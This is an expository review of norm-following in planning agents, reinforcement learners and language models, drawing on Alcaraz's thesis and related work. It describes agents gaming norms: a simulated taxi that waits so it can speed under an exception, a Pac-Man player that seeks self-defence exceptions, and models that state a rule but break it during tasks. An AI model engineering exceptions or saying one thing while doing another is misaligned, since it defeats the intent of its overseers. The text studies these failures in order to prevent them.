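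They mention that a designer can add an action of doing nothing, which would solve the problem here. It wouldn't help the robot at the fire exit, whose norms require it to move. The designer needs a second rule for choosing which violation to commit in such cases, and strict priority is one candidate.

### A planner that trades goals against norms

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, deliberately allow violations. They argue that an agent may be better off violating a norm if compliance would rule out an important goal or a more important norm. Their planner considers sequences of actions, including ones that violate norms, and gives each plan a score:

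utility of a plan = value of the goals it achieves − cost of the norms it violates

An example is a system that advises rescuers after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, medicines and water. Organising a camp for survivors is worth 18 and requires a secure area and a shelter. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units after shocks are detected, with a penalty of 5 for violating it. Another requires the rescuers to stop distributing water within two time units after poison is detected, with a penalty of 10.

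Suppose the hospital can't run if the water is stopped, while the camp can go ahead either way. A plan that stops the water scores 18. A plan that keeps distributing it scores 25 + 18 − 10 = 33, so the planner recommends leaving the poisoned water running. The cost of 10 is the only term in the formula that represents all the harm the norm is meant to prevent, including harm to the people who drink the water, and it is clearly too low here. The planner would recommend stopping the water if the cost were above 25.

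Repeated violations do add up, because each detection of poison creates a new instance of the obligation with its own penalty. Ignoring three detections would carry a total penalty of 30, more than the hospital is worth. Timing matters less than it should, because a goal earns the same value whenever the plan achieves it. The planner can therefore wait until the ban on building expires without losing any value, although in a real disaster the survivors would spend longer without shelter.

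The planner can also recommend a plan that is worse than doing nothing, because a sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal. Suppose the hospital is the only achievable goal and the penalty for violating the norm about water is 100. The best plan then has a utility of 25 − 100 = −75, and the planner still recommends it. Allowing an empty plan with a utility of 0 would fix this.

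Shams and colleagues prove that their program is sound and complete, meaning that it finds exactly the plans their formal model allows. The proof can't show that the values and costs are right. Because the norms concern which actions occur and when, the utility function ranges over trajectories.

### Supervisors and restraining bolts

The planner is given the effects of each action in advance, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover them by trial and error. Several researchers have tried to make reinforcement learners follow norms while they learn. Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and colleagues built a normative supervisor, a separate program that works out which actions are legal and lets the learner choose only among those. They tested it on a "vegan" version of the game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts.

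Alcaraz (2026), in the University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, makes two objections to this design. First, a legal action can lead to an unavoidable violation later. If the delivery robot may enter either of two streets, and the more valuable one ends where every further move is illegal, the supervisor still lets the robot enter that street. Second, when no legal action is left, the learner has to pick an illegal one without having learned how many further violations each would lead to.

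De Giacomo and colleagues introduced restraining bolts to reinforcement learning in 2019, naming them after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*. A bolt is a module that tracks the agent's behaviour over time and raises or lowers its reward according to a rule about that history. The agent can therefore respond to norms that depend on earlier events, such as treating two applicants alike.

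A bolt is still a penalty or a bonus, so someone has to set its size. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, acknowledge that earlier versions relied on trial and error to do this. They treat each norm as a separate objective, use an algorithm to choose the weights so that more important norms take priority, and prove guarantees about minimising violations. In the garden example, the algorithm would have to find a weight above 7. This removes much of the practical difference between a penalty and strict priority, at least in environments where the possible gains have a known limit.

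### Separate estimates of reward and violations

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, keeps reward and violations separate from the start. Its name compares the learner to Pinocchio, who wants only reward, and a component called the judge to Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. For every action available in a given state, the learner estimates the total reward and the number of violations to expect. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

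The judge decides what counts as a violation by comparing arguments from different stakeholders. Suppose a self-driving taxi stops on a city road to pick up a customer, although a norm forbids stopping there. The taxi company's model contains an exception for taxis, but under the police's model the exception does not hold if there is a parking space nearby. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. Here there is a space nearby and nothing attacks the police's argument, so the exception does not stand and the norm applies.

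Alcaraz gives these invented estimates for the taxi before it reaches the customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. With a penalty below 40 for each violation, it would stop on the road. Alcaraz rejects penalties because, if the reward has no upper limit, the agent may always find a gain large enough to justify a violation. This is correct, but many tasks have a limit, and a designer who knows the limit can set the penalty above it.

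Even then, the two designs treat risk differently. Suppose any journey carries a one in a million chance of a violation, while staying parked carries none. Under strict priority, the taxi never leaves, whatever the fare. With a penalty of 1,000, the risk lowers the journey's expected value by only 0.001. An absolute prohibition has the same problem with small risks as strict priority.

Alcaraz offers a variant with a tolerance margin. In his example, action a has 0 expected violations and a reward of 10, action b has 1 expected violation and a reward of 20, and action c has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. Under strict priority, the agent picks a. With a margin of 0.3, it keeps both a and c as options and picks c, which has the higher reward. The margin also helps when learning hasn't finished and two equally good actions have slightly different estimates. But it applies separately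 to each decision, so an agent that accepts 0.2 expected violations ten times in a row can expect two violations in total.

Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid, with three norms about pavements, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, the taxi committed no violations and earned a reward of 77, out of a possible 79 for a compliant taxi. In a second version, it earned the maximum of 140.5. In another layout, where the taxi could save time by crossing one square of pavement, the version that tolerated one violation crossed it and the strict version didn't.

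These results show that the method works in a small world where someone has already written down the norms and arguments. Both taxis used Alcaraz's design, so the tests don't show whether it does better than a well-chosen penalty. He reports that the agents coped when a simulated operator randomly switched off the exception to the speed limit.

### Agents that bring about their own exceptions

In the second version of the taxi test, the agent learned to speed without breaking any norms, which Alcaraz hadn't intended. The norms allowed a taxi to exceed the speed limit if it was running late, and a taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late. Waiting without a passenger carried no penalty in this version, so the taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger and then drove fast.

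In one version of vegan Pac-Man, the player may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has a reason to move next to orange ghosts. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and it can occur in any design that counts only violations.

To discourage this, Alcaraz distinguishes violating a norm from not complying with it. A taxi that speeds under a valid exception does not comply with the speed limit, but does not violate it either. He also adds an estimate of how likely each action is to bring about an exception. An agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The simplest of his three methods minimises violations first, then non-compliance under exceptions for which the agent is responsible, with reward as the last priority.

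One of his examples is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. If it only maximizes reward, it waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds to make up the time. With the simplest method, it leaves on time. The method works less well for a car that may drive on the pavement to get past an obstacle in the road. The car didn't put the obstacle there, so it uses the pavement even when there is another legal route. A second method corrects this by preferring the most compliant route to each goal. A third also excuses an agent that causes an exception to apply while pursuing some other legitimate goal.

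Alcaraz compared the methods in six small test cases.

| Method | Correct out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | 1 |
| Add responsibility for exceptions | 4 |
| Also prefer the most compliant route to a goal | 5 |
| Also excuse exceptions that serve another goal | 6 |

The cases are tiny and deterministic. Alcaraz also designed them around his own definition of norm avoidance, so a perfect score mainly shows that the third method implements that definition. He accepts that people might disagree about one case, where a household agent uses less shared energy to help its neighbours and thereby gains permission to buy more. Anyone who thinks the agent shouldn't then use that permission would prefer the second method.

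His test of responsibility may be too strict in a less predictable world. Suppose a car can take a main road with a 1% chance of an obstacle or a side street with a 0.5% chance. If it takes the main road to save time and meets an obstacle, the test makes it responsible for the exception, even though it didn't choose that road in order to drive on the pavement. The same would be true of a person who adopted a dog for company just before a lockdown that let dog owners go out. The agent's reason for acting is what matters in both cases, and the estimates don't record it. The third method comes closest to doing so, but it needs the designer to list the goals that count as legitimate.

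### Learning rewards and learning norms

All these designs need someone to write the norms. A system can instead try to learn from people's behaviour, either the rewards they seek or the norms they follow. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticised the proposal to rely on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what people do. They argued that norms involve time and counterfactuals in ways that simple models of behaviour don't capture, and favoured a hybrid approach. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) wrote norms as formulas about sequences of events and had an agent manage conflicts between them where outcomes were partly random. They tested this only on a simulated vacuum cleaner.

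Whether a system learns rewards or norms affects how it acts in situations it hasn't observed. Suppose it watches drivers wait at red lights on empty roads, and the longest wait is two minutes. A system that learns rewards can infer that drivers mind running a light more than a two-minute delay. It can't tell how much more, so it may drive on if a light stays red for three minutes. A system that learns the norm "never enter on red" will wait for an hour, even if the light is broken and every driver it watched would have gone. Both systems fit the same data, but they act differently because of what each can represent.

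A characteristic mistake in learning norms is to treat convenience as duty. Alcaraz raises this objection to a method by Scheutz and Little that infers obligations from recorded behaviour. If everyone takes the lift to the tenth floor, the method may infer that people ought to take it. It may also learn from people who were breaking the norms. Nobody objects when someone takes the stairs, so a system could avoid the first mistake by observing people's reactions, but it would need data on disapproval as well as conduct.

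Alcaraz uses learning for a narrower task. His algorithm starts from a known norm or decision and learns the exceptions as a set of arguments that attack one another. On a dataset of choices about whom to save in a road accident, it predicted 98.4% of the decisions. People can also read the resulting arguments. In one case, the algorithm's output was to save two people who were crossing legally instead of five who were not, and the stated reason was the legality of the crossing.

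### Preferences that language models report

Developers of large language models don't write in a utility function or a list of permitted actions, as these designers do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether such models have a utility function anyway. They repeatedly asked models which of two described states of the world they would prefer, and fitted a utility to each description. Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better, and their choices between lotteries followed expected utility more closely. Some results were disturbing. For example, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries well above lives in others.

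Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned this kind of evidence in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested several models on surveys and preference questions, and found that the answers were unstable when the format changed. A forced choice between two options also can't record that a model is indifferent, so a slight but consistent lean can look like a firm preference. Random answers wouldn't explain why Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fit a ranking better. But the exact exchange rates between lives are much less reliable than the general trend.

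Neither result is much evidence about norms. Someone who refuses to kill one person to stop five killings can still prefer a world with one death to a world with five. If researchers asked her only which state she preferred, they would fit the same utilities to her as to someone who would kill. A model can therefore rank states coherently and still have a side constraint on its actions. To detect the constraint, researchers would have to ask questions that vary the act and hold its results fixed, as the experiments with money did.

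### How the word "must" changes judgements

Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked language models about obligations directly. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, they took sentences about everyday situations that involve no obligation and added words such as "must" or "ought to". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as expressing an obligation, and 98% of the altered ones. The other five models in this comparison also changed their answers, classifying between 54% and 96% of the altered sentences that way. Adding "must not" had a similar effect.

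People respond to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), their average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

Part of the effect probably comes from how the question is worded. "You must bring sandwiches" is grammatically deontic, even if nobody has a duty to bring them. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models gave almost no positive answers for everyday sentences, with or without "must". Several other models were still influenced by the word. Adding two positive and two negative examples and a request to explain the reasoning also helped, reducing the average share of positive answers for everyday sentences containing words like "must" from 88% to 28%.

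The bias also largely disappeared when the models had to apply an obligation. Park and colleagues wrote 110 stories in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, and asked the models whether that person must still comply. Adding "must" made little difference to their answers. So a model can overrate the force of a word when classifying a sentence but not rely on that word when reasoning about a case. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

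### Prohibitions in developers' own rules

Developers' published rules for their models tend to frame the most serious prohibitions as limits on the model's own acts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a short list of hard constraints, including a ban on helping anyone create biological weapons. It states that these restrict what Claude does and aren't goals for it to promote. Claude must never assist an attack with such weapons, but the constraint doesn't require it to do whatever would prevent one. This is Nozick's distinction between a side constraint and a utilitarianism of rights. The constitution has Claude weigh considerations in most other matters, so it combines a filter with something closer to a utility function.

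It also points out that Claude can always satisfy all the hard constraints at once, because it can always refuse. Like doing nothing in Odelstad and Boman's system, refusing works because the constraints only forbid actions. A hard constraint that required Claude to act could conflict with the others.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* reaches a similar position in a different way. It tells models not to pursue goals beyond those their instructions entail, such as enforcing law or morality, so a model that follows it won't break one rule to stop other people from breaking five.

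A developer's written rules are less binding than a filter in a program. Odelstad and Boman's robots can't make a forbidden move, because the program removes it before they choose. A written rule influences training, but the trained model may or may not act on it. Asking the model about the rule is a weak check, since it may describe the rule perfectly and still break it during a long task. A better test, as with people at the traffic light, would vary the gain from breaking the rule in real tasks. If a model takes the forbidden route when it is worth 12 but not when it is worth 6, the model is weighing the rule against the gain, even if it describes the rule as a limit.
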